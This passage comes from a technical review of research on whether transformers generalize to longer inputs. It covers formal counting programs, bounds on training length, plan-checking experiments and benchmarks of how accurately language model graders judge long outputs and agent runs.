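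Yang, Veseli and colleagues ran a much larger test with 125 languages and strings of up to 500 symbols, ten times the training length. They used an algorithm to decide whether each language has a program, so the predictions no longer depended on anyone's skill at writing one. Networks stayed nearly perfect on the languages with programs, but on the others their accuracy collapsed once strings were slightly longer than those in training.

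These results show what transformers can do under favorable conditions. For each language, the researchers chose the network size that did best on the longest strings, then plotted the best of up to five successful training runs. The failures are more convincing because even the best network failed, but the successes may not be typical. As in Liu and colleagues' automaton experiments, the researchers also trained the networks on the correct state after every symbol.

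Suppose a log can contain at most 50 toggles, and the checker must accept it if the number is even. This rule has a C-RASP program, which lists the acceptable counts (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50), yet transformers fail to generalize on it. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains this apparent counterexample with a refinement that takes the program's size into account. A program for "more than k toggles" has to contain only the number k, so its size grows with the number of digits in k. A parity program for logs with at most k toggles has to list about k/2 counts.

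They prove that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the size of the program. This bound is polynomial in k for "more than k toggles" but exponential in k for parity up to k. Because these are upper bounds, they don't prove that bounded parity needs that many examples, though the experiments are consistent with it. The list of counts is essentially the table that the light-switch network had to memorize, so the theory and the earlier experiments point to the same weakness.

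The strongest evidence against the original conjecture comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Washington. Cheng argued that earlier researchers had tested only a few handpicked tasks. Cheng generated RASP-L programs automatically, kept the shortest version of each, and trained six-layer transformers on 137 of the resulting tasks. The networks were almost perfect at the training lengths but got almost nothing exactly right on longer inputs.

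Part of the problem was that the networks sometimes stopped at the wrong point. Cheng's tasks required an output as long as the input, and in about 13% of cases the content was right but the length was wrong. The task of finding the most frequent symbol is a clear example.

| Form of the answer | Accuracy, 41–50 symbols | Accuracy, 91–100 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| The symbol, written once | 98% | 92% |
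| The symbol, repeated once per input symbol | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with the correct length supplied | 93% | 90% |

Networks still failed on most of the other tasks when Cheng supplied the correct length. But the conjecture concerns programs that predict the next token, and Cheng's programs convert a whole input into a whole output. To write the output one symbol at a time, a network has to keep track of which input position it has reached. Even returning the input unchanged becomes the task of copying a string with repeated symbols, which Zhou and colleagues had listed as hard. Cheng also used the same training settings for every task. The thesis therefore doesn't refute the conjecture as Zhou and colleagues stated it, but it does show that a small change in the form of a task can easily make a prediction wrong.

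A checker that returns one verdict avoids the stopping problem. But using C-RASP requires knowing the exact rule the checker should follow. Researchers have extended the language to C*-RASP, which covers checking plans, but nobody has a formal definition of a good essay or a sound argument in ordinary prose.

### How long must the training inputs be?

If a rule has a C-RASP program, some finite training length is enough for the idealized learner to generalize to longer inputs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that there is no general formula for computing that length from the program's size, even for programs that need only two layers of counting.

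No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever accepts an input, but a formula for the input length N sufficient to learn any given program would make this possible. One could compute N for the program and run it on every string of up to N symbols. If it rejected them all, it would have to reject every longer string too, because otherwise a learner trained on strings up to that length could not tell it apart from a program that always rejects.

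C-RASP programs can also encode equations in whole numbers. The counts of different symbols serve as the variables, and a program can enforce x · y = z by requiring the string to contain y blocks of equal size. The program accepts some string only if the equations have a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for all such equations, whether a solution exists, which settled Hilbert's tenth problem. The sufficient training length must therefore grow faster than any function a computer could calculate.

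This result is about the worst program of each size. Some rules, such as "more a's than b's", are easy to learn from short strings. But the result rules out any general procedure for certifying that a training set is long enough, even for a learner that has every string up to a given length and fits them all perfectly.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues get a more useful answer for a restricted class of programs, which can compare counts with fixed numbers ("at least 20 a's") but not with each other ("more a's than b's"). These programs correspond to transformers that round all their numbers to a fixed precision, including those inside attention. For this class, training strings of exponential length are always enough and sometimes necessary. For example, the number in the rule "exactly 1,000,000 a's" takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the shortest string that satisfies the rule has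 a million symbols. A learner that sees only shorter strings can't distinguish this rule from one that rejects everything.

A different approach is to allow small errors. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, asked how long the inputs must be so that two networks that agree to within ε on all of them also roughly agree on everything longer. For one-layer networks, they prove that the length need be no more than a constant multiple of the larger of

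2^(p/γ) and L² Δ⁷ |Σ|⁶ τ² / ε².

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the length of the repeating cycle in the positional encoding, |Σ| is the number of different symbols, and τ is how far back the network can use exact relative position. In the second expression, halving the permitted error quadruples the bound, and doubling the number of symbols multiplies it by 64. The first expression can be even larger, at about 4 billion with 16 bits of precision and a gap of 0.5. Izzo and colleagues suspect that the true requirement is often much smaller.

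The proof by Izzo and colleagues takes any long string and constructs a short one that has almost the same effect on both networks. For one-layer networks, this mostly means preserving the proportions of the different symbols. If the networks agree on the short string, they must nearly agree on the long one. Izzo and colleagues also prove a bound for two-layer networks. This bound doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because their networks can't respond sharply to tiny differences, while a C-RASP program can change its output when a count changes by one.

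In their experiments, the error on longer inputs rose to a plateau, which was lower with longer training inputs and higher for more complex tasks. This is encouraging for tasks that call for an approximate average, but a checker may have to answer yes or no when the two sides are almost equal, and then a small error can reverse its answer.

The bounds for average error require longer inputs to resemble shorter ones. Izzo and colleagues give the example of a symbol that appears only in strings beyond a certain length. A network trained only on shorter strings cannot learn what the symbol means. A long proof or software project may likewise involve kinds of dependence that short ones never contain.

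### A few long strings or many short ones

Developers have to choose both how many training examples to collect and how long to make them. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026), Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn analyzed the two choices together and found that making examples longer can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them.

One of their test tasks is to decide whether a string contains every letter of an alphabet. If the alphabet has 15 letters, the shortest string that contains them all is 15 letters long, but a random string of that length almost never does. The table shows how much random data it takes, on average, to get one string with every letter.

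| String length | Chance of containing all 15 letters | Strings needed | Total letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0003% | 335,000 | 5 million |
| 30 | 8.8% | 11 | 340 |
| 45 | 48% | 2.1 | 94 |
| 60 | 78% | 1.3 | 77 |
| 120 | 99.6% | 1.0 | 120 |

Doubling the length from 15 to 30 letters reduces the total amount of text by a factor of about 15,000. Beyond 60 letters, extra length does not help, because nearly every string already contains the whole alphabet.

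The general theorem extends this reasoning to any rule that a fixed-precision transformer without positional encodings can follow. Henry and colleagues imagine a machine that reads a string and records whether the learned network and the correct one have disagreed. They show that this machine can never return to a state it has left, so it can change state at most C times, where C depends on the networks. If the strings are random and there are s different symbols, each new symbol has at least a 1/s chance of moving the machine forward until it reaches a final state. Let a(K) be the chance of at least C successes in K tries, each with probability 1/s. With N training strings of up to K symbols, the error rate at every greater length is, with high probability, at most

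(s / (s − 1)) · B / (N · a(K)),

where B depends on the sizes of the two networks and the required level of confidence. If K is less than C, a(K) is zero and the theorem promises nothing, however many strings there are. When K equals C, a(K) is only 1/s^C. Increasing K to s · C raises it to about a half, which reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of at least s^C/2.

The theorem assumes a learner called Guess & Check, which tries random weights until it finds a network that gets every training example right. Henry and colleagues chose it because ordinary training also seems more likely to find solutions that take up a large share of the possible weights, but they don't consider it a full model of training. The networks the theorem covers are also weaker than C-RASP and can't decide whether a string has more a's than b's. Because the constants are so large, the theorem predicts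 the shape of the trade-off but not how many examples a real network needs.

To see whether the trade-off appears in practice, Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers by the usual gradient methods on three families of tasks, then tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. When the training strings were longer, the networks needed substantially fewer of them, in roughly the pattern the theory predicts. The researchers kept only the runs that reached perfect accuracy on the training data, so the results don't show how often training fails altogether.

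A 2021 study of addition by Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues, cited by Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, had suggested something similar. Language models trained on 15-digit sums could not add 20-digit numbers, whether they had 50 million parameters or 3 billion. Training on 30-digit sums did allow models to add 60-digit numbers, but beyond a certain point more examples made little difference.

Length may matter mainly because long random strings contain events that short ones rarely do. If so, developers could also add those events to the training data directly. Zhou and colleagues did this for addition written from the leftmost digit, with markers to line up the digits. The networks failed on longer sums in which a carry crossed the whole number when they were trained on random sums, but generalized to those cases when the training sums were chosen so that carries of every length were equally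 common. Liu and colleagues likewise reduced flip-flop errors by adding training strings that were no longer than the rest.

These results don't establish how few long examples would be enough in a training set that is otherwise short. Henry and colleagues' theorem assumes that training strings are drawn uniformly from all strings of up to K symbols, and most of those are close to the maximum length. With a two-symbol alphabet, about half have exactly K symbols. Real training data for a grader is also not random. A developer could double the length of every proof without adding a case in which the last page contradicts an assumption on the first.

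## What happens when a network is trained to check?

If a checking rule can be written as a C-RASP program, a transformer trained to check short outputs should also work on long ones. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, where plans are lists of actions meant to turn a starting situation into a desired one. Plans suit this test because a computer can label them with certainty and a small change in the rules can turn an easy check into a flip-flop or parity problem.

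### What a plan checker has to do

Suppose a robot and a ball are in room A, and the goal is to get the ball into room B. The plan "pick up the ball, move to B, drop the ball" is valid. If the robot moves first, it can't pick up the ball, which is still in A. If the plan stops after the move, every action is possible, but the goal isn't met because the robot is still holding the ball. To catch both faults, a checker must confirm that each action is possible when the robot takes it and that the goal holds at the end.

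A situation is a set of facts, such as "the ball is in room A". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The starting situation is s₁, and s_{i+1} is the situation after action i. A plan of n actions is valid if s_i meets the preconditions of action i for every i from 1 to n, and s_{n+1} meets the goal.

A planning domain is a set of rules about which actions exist and what they do. Sarrof and colleagues distinguish four kinds.

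| Kind of domain | What actions can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | Only make facts true | Visiting a city adds it to the cities visited |
| Well-formed | Make facts true or false, and every listed effect must change something | A color can go into a bag only if the bag doesn't already contain it |
| General STRIPS | Make facts true or false, with or without changing anything | Adding a color that is already in the bag is allowed and does nothing |
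| Conditional effects | Have effects that depend on the current situation | Pressing a button turns a light on if it is off, and off if it is on |

STRIPS is the standard notation for planning problems and dates from 1971. Delete-free domains are usually unrealistic, but planning programs use them to estimate how far away a goal is.

### Why redundant actions make checking harder

In a domain called Colors, actions add balls of one color to a bag or remove them. Suppose the bag starts empty and the goal is for it to contain a red ball.

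| Step | Plan 1 | Red in the bag? | Plan 2 | Red in the bag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add red | Yes | Add red | Yes |
| 2 | Remove red | No | Add red | Yes |
| 3 | Add red | Yes | Remove red | No |

Both plans have two additions and one removal, but only Plan 1 reaches the goal.

The well-formed version of Colors forbids the second step of Plan 2, because red is already in the bag. Legal additions and removals of red must then alternate, so counting them is enough to determine the state. For any fact p, let

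N_p(i) = (actions up to i that make p true) − (actions up to i that make p false).

If p was false at the start, it is true after action i exactly when N_p(i) = 1. If p was true at the start, it is still true when N_p(i) = 0. A C-RASP program can compute these numbers, compare them with each action's preconditions, and count the illegal actions. It accepts the plan if no action is illegal and every goal fact holds at the end.

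The counts can go wrong after an illegal action. In Plan 2, N is 1 at the end, which would wrongly put red in the bag. This error doesn't affect the verdict, because the program has already counted the illegal step and will reject the plan whatever comes later. The same was true of the robot's corridor when bumping into a wall invalidated the whole log.

Delete-free domains are even easier. A fact is true if it was true at the start or if at least one action has made it true, so redundant actions don't matter.

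In the general STRIPS version of Colors, both plans are legal, so the checker must tell them apart by their results. It has to find the latest action that affected red, which is the flip-flop task. Sarrof and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can recognize the valid plans even in a tiny domain with one fact and three actions that are always allowed. One action makes the fact true, one makes it false and one does nothing. A plan is valid exactly when its last action, ignoring the one that does nothing, makes the fact true. Checking computer code poses the same difficulty, because a program may assign a variable a value it already holds.

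The obstacle is again what transformers learn, not what they can represent. Sarrof and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Carlos Núñez-Molina and colleagues that a transformer whose attention selects single positions can check STRIPS plans when the set of objects is fixed.

Conditional effects can make plans even harder to check. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light on a grid toggles it and its immediate neighbors, and the goal is to turn every light off. A plan succeeds only if the total number of presses on each light and its neighbors is odd for lights that start on and even for lights that start off. Checking a plan therefore requires computing the parity of these presses for every light.

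These negative results show only that some STRIPS and conditional domains have no program. Sarrof and colleagues examined the ten domains in the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and found that 70% were well-formed. One exception is Satellite, in which a satellite may take an image that it already has. This redundancy would not make a counting program fail. No action deletes an image, so a single earlier "take image" action is enough to show that the satellite has it.

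### Longer plans with more objects

A C-RASP program for Colors needs separate counts for each color-bag pair. This works if the set of colors and bags is fixed, but longer plans often involve more objects, and a program can't contain lines for objects it has no names for.

Sarrof and colleagues therefore created C*-RASP, which divides the symbols into two groups. Action names and types of fact form a fixed list, and a program can look for any of them directly. Object names belong to a list that can keep growing, and a program can only compare them with one another. Suppose the plan contains "add red bag-1", with the word "bag-1" at position i, and another addition ends at position j. If c_i is the symbol at position i, the two actions concern the same color and bag when

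c_i = c_j and c_{i−1} = c_{j−1}.

One line of a program can count the earlier positions j that match in this way. The same line works for ten objects or a thousand because it contains no object names.

They then extend Huang and colleagues' length-generalization theorem to this setting, where the idealized learner sees only a limited number of object names in training. If the rule has a C*-RASP program and the training inputs are long enough, the learner is also correct on inputs that are up to twice as long and contain more objects. Such programs exist for checking plans in delete-free and well-formed domains. Parity and the flip-flop still have no C*-RASP program, because C*-RASP is no more expressive than C-RASP when the set of symbols is fixed.

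The theorem covers transformers that give a verdict without writing intermediate steps, and it has the same restriction on positional encodings as the original.

### Training on 100 actions and testing on 200

Sarrof and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture. Each training text contained a starting situation, a plan of 11 to 100 actions, a goal and the word "correct" or "incorrect". They then tested the networks on plans of 101 to 200 actions. Half of the plans were valid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

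They used three domains, each in two versions. Colors had well-formed and general STRIPS versions, and Lights Out had well-formed and conditional versions. In Heavy Grippers, a robot carries balls between rooms and must recharge before lifting heavy ones. Its well-formed and delete-free versions both have C*-RASP programs.

In Colors, both versions reached nearly perfect accuracy at the training lengths. In the main test, longer plans also had more objects, so Sarrof and colleagues ran further tests that varied plan length and the number of objects separately.

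| Colors test | Well-formed | General STRIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 actions, 13 objects | 99.98% | 80.2% |
| 100 actions, 14 objects | 99.98% | 71.7% |
| 100 actions, 15 objects | 99.5% | 66.6% |
| 141–160 actions, 15 objects | 99.9% | 67.1% |
| 181–200 actions, 15 objects | 99.3% | 63.5% |

The general STRIPS network failed as the theory predicts, but plan length contributed surprisingly little. With 15 objects, it scored only 66.6% on plans no longer than those in training, and doubling the length lowered its score by only about three more percentage points. Training plans of 100 actions had about 25 pairs of a color and a bag, or roughly ten objects, while 15 objects make about 56 pairs. Each pair then comes up about once in 56 actions instead of once in 25, so the latest relevant action tends to be further back. The checker also has more pairs to get right. Tests using only familiar plan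 lengths and numbers of objects would not have revealed this failure.

In Heavy Grippers, accuracy on the well-formed version stayed at 100% as the number of objects rose to 140, and fell to 98.1% on plans of 180 to 199 actions. On plans of that length, accuracy on the delete-free version dropped to 90.1%, even though a program exists for its rule. An error rate of about one in ten is high for a checker, and a theorem about an idealized learner can't rule it out.

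Three features of the experiment limit what it shows about ordinary training. Sarrof and colleagues chose the best checkpoints using validation plans that included the longer lengths. The object names in the Colors tests came from a pool that training also used, so the tests had more objects at once but no unknown names. The two versions of Colors also differ in how much practice the networks get at tracking the state when they learn to predict each next word. In one version, the next action in a well-formed plan depends on what is already in the bag, so predicting it gives the network this practice. In the general version, every action is always allowed, so next-word prediction doesn't.

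### Rewriting Lights Out

The network failed most clearly on the conditional version of Lights Out. Its accuracy stayed at chance even on plans of the training lengths, so it had not learned the task at all. Liu and colleagues had successfully trained transformers on parity at a fixed length, but they supplied the correct state after every symbol, while this network got only one verdict for each plan.

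Sarrof and colleagues then rewrote the same puzzle as a well-formed domain. The new version replaces the single action for pressing the corner light with eight, one for each combination of on and off among that light and its two neighbors. A plan can use an action only when the lights match its description. This turns 25 actions into 512, but each one now has fixed effects that always change something. Accuracy became nearly perfect at both the training lengths and longer ones.

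The rewriting shifts work from the checker to the writer of the plan, who has to state what the lights are doing at each press. The checker only has to confirm those statements by counting. Similarly, checking a sum is easier than adding because the claimed answer reveals the carries.

However, the near-perfect accuracy doesn't show that the network found the counting solution that the theorem proves exists. Sarrof and colleagues describe making the invalid Lights Out plans by replacing the last press of a valid plan with a different one. Just before the last press of a valid plan, the only lights still on are the ones that press will turn off, so its description lists every light it affects as on. Any other press would affect at least one light that is off, and its description would have to list that light as off. A network could therefore judge all of these plans correctly from the last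 action alone, whatever their length. Changing presses in the middle of the plan would be a better test.

None of these experiments compares checking plans with producing them. For general STRIPS problems, an algorithm can check a plan in polynomial time, while finding one is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be far harder. Sarrof and colleagues warn that this difference may not carry over to transformers. They cite a 2023 study in which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues found that language models were better at checking plans than at producing them in one STRIPS domain, though still poor overall. They also cite a later study in which Kaya Stechly and colleagues found that language models struggled to check their own plans.

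### Judging a string or producing an answer

Earlier work on simpler tasks allows a rough comparison. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. They had the networks produce answers instead of classifying inputs as valid or invalid because, they explained, a checker needs invalid examples to learn from, and no general method exists for choosing a sufficient finite set.

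In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained checkers on versions of many of the same tasks. Their networks read a whole string, such as a sum with its claimed answer, and accepted or rejected it. Training strings again had up to 40 symbols and test strings up to 500. About half of the invalid strings were random sequences, and the rest were valid strings with a few random edits.

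| Task | Transformer producing the answer | Transformer judging a string |
|---|---|---|
| Are the first and last symbols the same? | 96.4% | 99% |
| Parity | 52.0% | 56% |
| Final position after moves around a loop of five cells | 61.9% | 84% |
| Binary addition | 54.3% | 64% |
| Sorting numbers from 1 to 5 | 91.9% | 63% |

The first column gives the share of correct symbols for the best network, where guessing would score 20% on the loop and sorting tasks and 50% on the others. The second gives the share of correct verdicts averaged over ten networks, where guessing would always score 50%. Although these measures differ, the table gives little reason to expect a network to generalize further just because it is trained to check. The networks failed at both computing and checking parity, and although one transformer sorted long lists well, none could reliably judge whether a list was sorted.

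Recurrent networks allow a cleaner comparison on the loop task. The ones that Delétang and colleagues trained to state the final position were perfect on long inputs. None of the networks that Butoi and colleagues trained as checkers did better than 93%, and they struggled most with strings that had the right format but the wrong final position. Larger networks, more training data and more near-miss examples did not fix this.

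Random invalid strings also inflate the scores for addition. They almost never contain exactly one plus sign and one equals sign, so a checker that looked only for this format would get at least about 75% of verdicts right. The transformers averaged 64%, so they often misjudged even the format on longer strings. The best recurrent networks scored 92%, but all their errors were accepting wrong sums in the right format, so a checker can score that high and still be unreliable at checking sums, the one thing a user would want it for.

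For two tasks, including judging whether brackets balance, Butoi and colleagues also measured how the transformers' errors depended on the number of edits needed to make an invalid string valid. The transformers had the most trouble with strings that were only one or two edits away, even though the training data contained many of these. A long proof with a single false step is similarly close to a valid one.

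When a learned checker performs poorly, the reason may be that a single verdict gives a network very little information about the steps behind it. Butoi and colleagues tried adding a second training goal, such as predicting which symbols could validly come next. This helped in some cases and hurt in others, and training on verdicts alone was most often the best option.

### Checking longer lists of words

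In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) obtained a more encouraging result with a pretrained language model, Gemma-2B. They trained it to check answers to two tasks: sorting a list of words and joining the last letters of the words in a list. The training lists had two to four words, and the test lists had five or six.

In the test, a model generated several candidate answers for each list, and the checker picked the one it rated highest. The most successful checker wrote out its reasoning before answering "Yes" or "No". Its score for a candidate was the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 attempts. This selection method raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3%. A perfect checker could have done only slightly better with the same candidates, so most of the remaining failures must have been lists for which no candidate was right.

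Here checking generalized further than producing, since a model of the same size rarely got the longer lists right on its first try. But the test lists were at most two words longer than the longest in training. The checker also only had to rank candidates, which is easier than deciding whether a single answer is correct. If every candidate was wrong, its choice didn't affect the score, whereas a checker that approves outputs one at a time would need to reject them all. The ranking checker was trained partly on correct reasoning written by a program, and checkers that answered immediately solved substantially fewer problems.

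Zhang and colleagues also found that checkers became more accurate when their training included examples of correct solutions, and that a model trained to check as well as solve generated better solutions.

### Small networks that check their own steps

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 1 million to 16 million weights to do multiplication and Sudoku one step at a time. The same network checked each step after producing it and retried any step it rejected.

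Even a weak checker can help in this arrangement. Suppose a network takes a correct step with probability μ, rejects a correct step with probability e₋, and accepts a wrong one with probability e₊. In a simplified model with unlimited retries, the probability that an accepted step is correct is

μ(1 − e₋) / (μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊).

This is greater than μ whenever e₋ + e₊ is less than 1, meaning the checker is better than guessing. For example, if each step is right 90% of the time, a ten-step solution is entirely right 35% of the time. A checker that wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps and misses 30% of errors raises this to 70%. The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same throughout, which may not be true on longer or harder problems.

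Yu and colleagues trained the multiplication networks on numbers of up to eight digits and also tested them on nine and ten. The harder Sudoku puzzles had more blank cells, but the board stayed the same size. Within the training range, learning to check often made the smaller networks better at multiplication even when they didn't use their checks during testing. Using the checks usually improved accuracy further, as long as the network did not reject too many correct steps.

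Letting the network undo earlier steps helped in Sudoku but not in multiplication. A wrong Sudoku board often breaks a visible rule, such as by repeating a number within a row, but a wrong intermediate result in multiplication looks like any other number, and the only way to detect it is to redo the calculation.

The benefits were limited on numbers longer than those in training, although the 16-million-weight network improved significantly when its training labels marked individual parts of each step as right or wrong. Yu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the networks for correct final answers. This raised multiplication accuracy within the training range but hardly changed it on nine- and ten-digit numbers. After this training, the networks rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones.

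## Do language model graders get worse on longer outputs?

Language model graders often get worse on longer outputs, though not on every kind of output. They may have learned a shortcut that fails on longer outputs. But longer outputs also tend to address harder problems, contain more steps that the grader could misjudge, and make the important passages harder to find. Any of these could lower accuracy even if the grader hasn't learned a shortcut.

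In the experiments on small networks, the researchers chose the lengths of the training examples, so they knew which test lengths were new. Outsiders generally don't know the training lengths for commercial models. A benchmark can show how well such a model grades outputs of 10,000 tokens, but usually not whether those outputs are longer than the ones the model learned from.

### Reports, surveys and creative writing

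Chen and colleagues tested graders on six sets of long outputs that experts had judged. On five sets, graders had to rank the two outputs in each pair as the experts did. On the sixth, VerifyBench, they had to decide whether the final answer to a problem was correct. Graders received the outputs alone or with a rubric, reference material (such as a correct answer or an expert's report), or both. The table shows the average accuracy of six graders, leaving out creative writing because it has no reference answers.

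| Grader | Outputs alone | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 58.0% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 58.0% | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.2% | 62.1% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.4% | 62.3% | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.0% | 52.5% | 47.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 41.7% | 47.4% | 55.5% |

Across all 32 combinations of grader and setting, accuracy averaged 56.4%, which Chen and colleagues compare with 50% for guessing. That comparison is rough because a grader also has to match the experts' ties, and a refusal or an input too long for the model counts as wrong, which may help explain scores well below 50%.

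To study the effect of length, Chen and colleagues gave four of the stronger graders the outputs alone and divided each set into quarters by length.

| Set | Average tokens per output | Accuracy from shortest to longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific surveys (SurGE) | 28,758 | Falls |
| Research reports (DeepResearch Bench) | 18,013 | Peaks in the second quarter |
| Research reports (RealDeepResearch) | 10,131 | Falls |
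| Medical reviews (MA) | 4,764 | No consistent trend |
| Creative writing (WritingPreferenceBench) | 3,509 | No fall, and some graders improve |
| Worked answers (VerifyBench) | 3,053 | Falls |

Accuracy falls on both the set with the longest outputs and the set with the shortest, so the number of tokens can't fully explain the drop. Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect of length depends on the task.

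The sets where accuracy did not fall are weak evidence that length is harmless, because on two of them the graders were already close to the 50% expected from guessing. The four graders scored between 46% and 54% overall on medical reviews and between 56% and 59% on creative writing. Some graders also tended to favor the output in a particular position, either first or second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its preference in 62% of creative-writing pairs when Chen and colleagues swapped the order. This bias pushes accuracy toward 50% at every length and could hide a decline.

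The drop in accuracy on VerifyBench may have more to do with difficulty than with length. Without a reference answer, the grader nearly has to solve the problem itself, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Supplying the correct answer raised average accuracy on this set from 54.9% to 81.7%. If the drop disappeared when graders had the correct answer, difficulty would be the likely cause, but Chen and colleagues analyzed the effect of length only for graders without references. Each quarter of VerifyBench also contains only 79 outputs, so a single grader's accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

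One of their cases does look like a statistical shortcut. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Broad coverage and good organization often accompany a good answer, so a grader that relies on them will often be right, but a long response can have both without answering the question. A single case can't show how often this happens, and Chen and colleagues didn't test for the shortcut by varying coverage while keeping the quality of the answer fixed.

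In another case, Qwen3-Max gave 8.85 to a 14,000-token answer that described the wrong communication protocol, while the human score was 5.37. The grader had confused two technologies with similar names, a mistake it could also have made when grading a single paragraph.

### Finding the first mistake in a long run

Agents are language models that carry out a task over many steps, such as editing files and running commands. A grader reads the record of such a run as a long output made of separate steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) introduced TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs in which people marked the first mistake. An action counts as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point. Six leading models had to give the number of the first faulty step or report that there was none.

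| | Science | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps in a failed run | 11.7 | 27.8 | 34.8 |
| Median position of the first mistake | 2.5 | 14 | 7 |
| Exact step found, weakest to strongest grader | 36.8–63.2% | 7.2–26.8% | 22.7–32.3% |
| Within three steps, weakest to strongest grader | 76.3–84.2% | 17.3–48.7% | 39.9–54.2% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that mistakes get harder to find as runs get longer. The comparison between science and the other two domains fits this, but the domains also differ in subject matter. Computer-use runs were the longest on average, but all six graders found the exact step more often there than in software engineering. The ranking of the domains by grader accuracy matches the position of the first mistake better than it matches run length, though three domains are too few to be conclusive.

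Rahman and colleagues state that errors are also largest on the longest runs within each domain, which would be better evidence, but the paper has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be. Their measure of error is the average distance between the predicted and true step, which would tend to grow with length anyway because a wrong guess can be further off in a longer run.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, do report results within each type of task. They asked 20 language models to label every step in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. On the longest quarter of runs in each of four task sets, accuracy on individual steps was 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points lower, depending on the model. Accuracy at finding the first mistake was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. A version of Gemini that reasons before answering declined relatively little, while the version without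 reasoning declined a lot.

This comparison removes differences between task sets, but long and short runs within a set differ in other ways. In three of the four sets, failed runs were longer than successful ones. On GAIA, a set of research questions, failed runs averaged 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0. The longest quarter therefore probably contained more mistakes. Fan and colleagues also found that even the best graders called too many steps helpful, so they would score lower on runs with more mistakes, whatever the length.

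### How small errors add up

Suppose a grader checks a solution step by step and accepts it only if every step passes. If it wrongly rejects a correct step with probability e, independently each time, it rejects a correct solution of T steps with probability

1 − (1 − e)^T.

With a false alarm rate of 0.5% per step, the results are as follows.

| Steps in a correct solution | Chance of rejection |
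|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |

This grader rejects most correct 200-step solutions, even though it has learned no shortcut and judges step 200 as well as step 1. To keep the rejection rate at 9.5% for 200 steps, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.05% per step.

The formula overstates the problem if false alarms cluster in a few solutions. For example, a grader might flag every step that uses an unusual notation and no other steps. It would then reject the few solutions written that way, regardless of length, and accept the rest.

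Missed mistakes have the opposite effect. If a grader has a 30% chance of overlooking each faulty step, independently of the others, it misses all the faults in a solution with three of them only 2.7% of the time. A long solution with many faults can therefore be easier to reject than a short one with a single fault. Overall accuracy can rise or fall with length depending on how many of the long solutions are correct, so a test should report false alarms and missed mistakes separately.

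The TRAVERSE results show why this matters. Rahman and colleagues also scored the graders on the simpler question of whether a run contained a mistake at all. They used the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of flagged runs that really contain a mistake and R is the share of runs with a mistake that the grader flags. The best scores were 80.0% in science, 69.9% in software engineering and 88.2% in computer use. Because computer-use runs are about as long as software engineering runs, Rahman and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of this judgment doesn't track length.

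But F1 depends heavily on the share of test runs that contain a mistake. In computer use, that share is 75%, so a grader that flagged every run would score 85.7%. It would score 67.5% in software engineering and 54.3% in science. The best graders beat that baseline by only about 2.5 points in the two domains with long runs, compared with nearly 26 points in science.

The published figures also imply how often each grader flagged a run that contained no mistake.

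| | Average steps in a correct run | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 7.3 | 11% | 23% | 0% |
| Computer use | 31.1 | 80% | 70% | 51% |
| Software engineering | 35.8 | 55% | 48% | 17% |

All three graders raised far more false alarms in the domains with long runs. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 11% of runs averaging 7.3 steps, which would mean about 1.6% per step if its false alarms were independent. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 43% of software engineering runs and 39% of computer-use runs. It actually flagged 55% and 80%. False alarms adding up over more steps could therefore account for much of the increase in software engineering, but only about half the level in computer use. This estimate is rough because it uses average lengths and the graders read each run as a whole instead of giving a verdict on every step.

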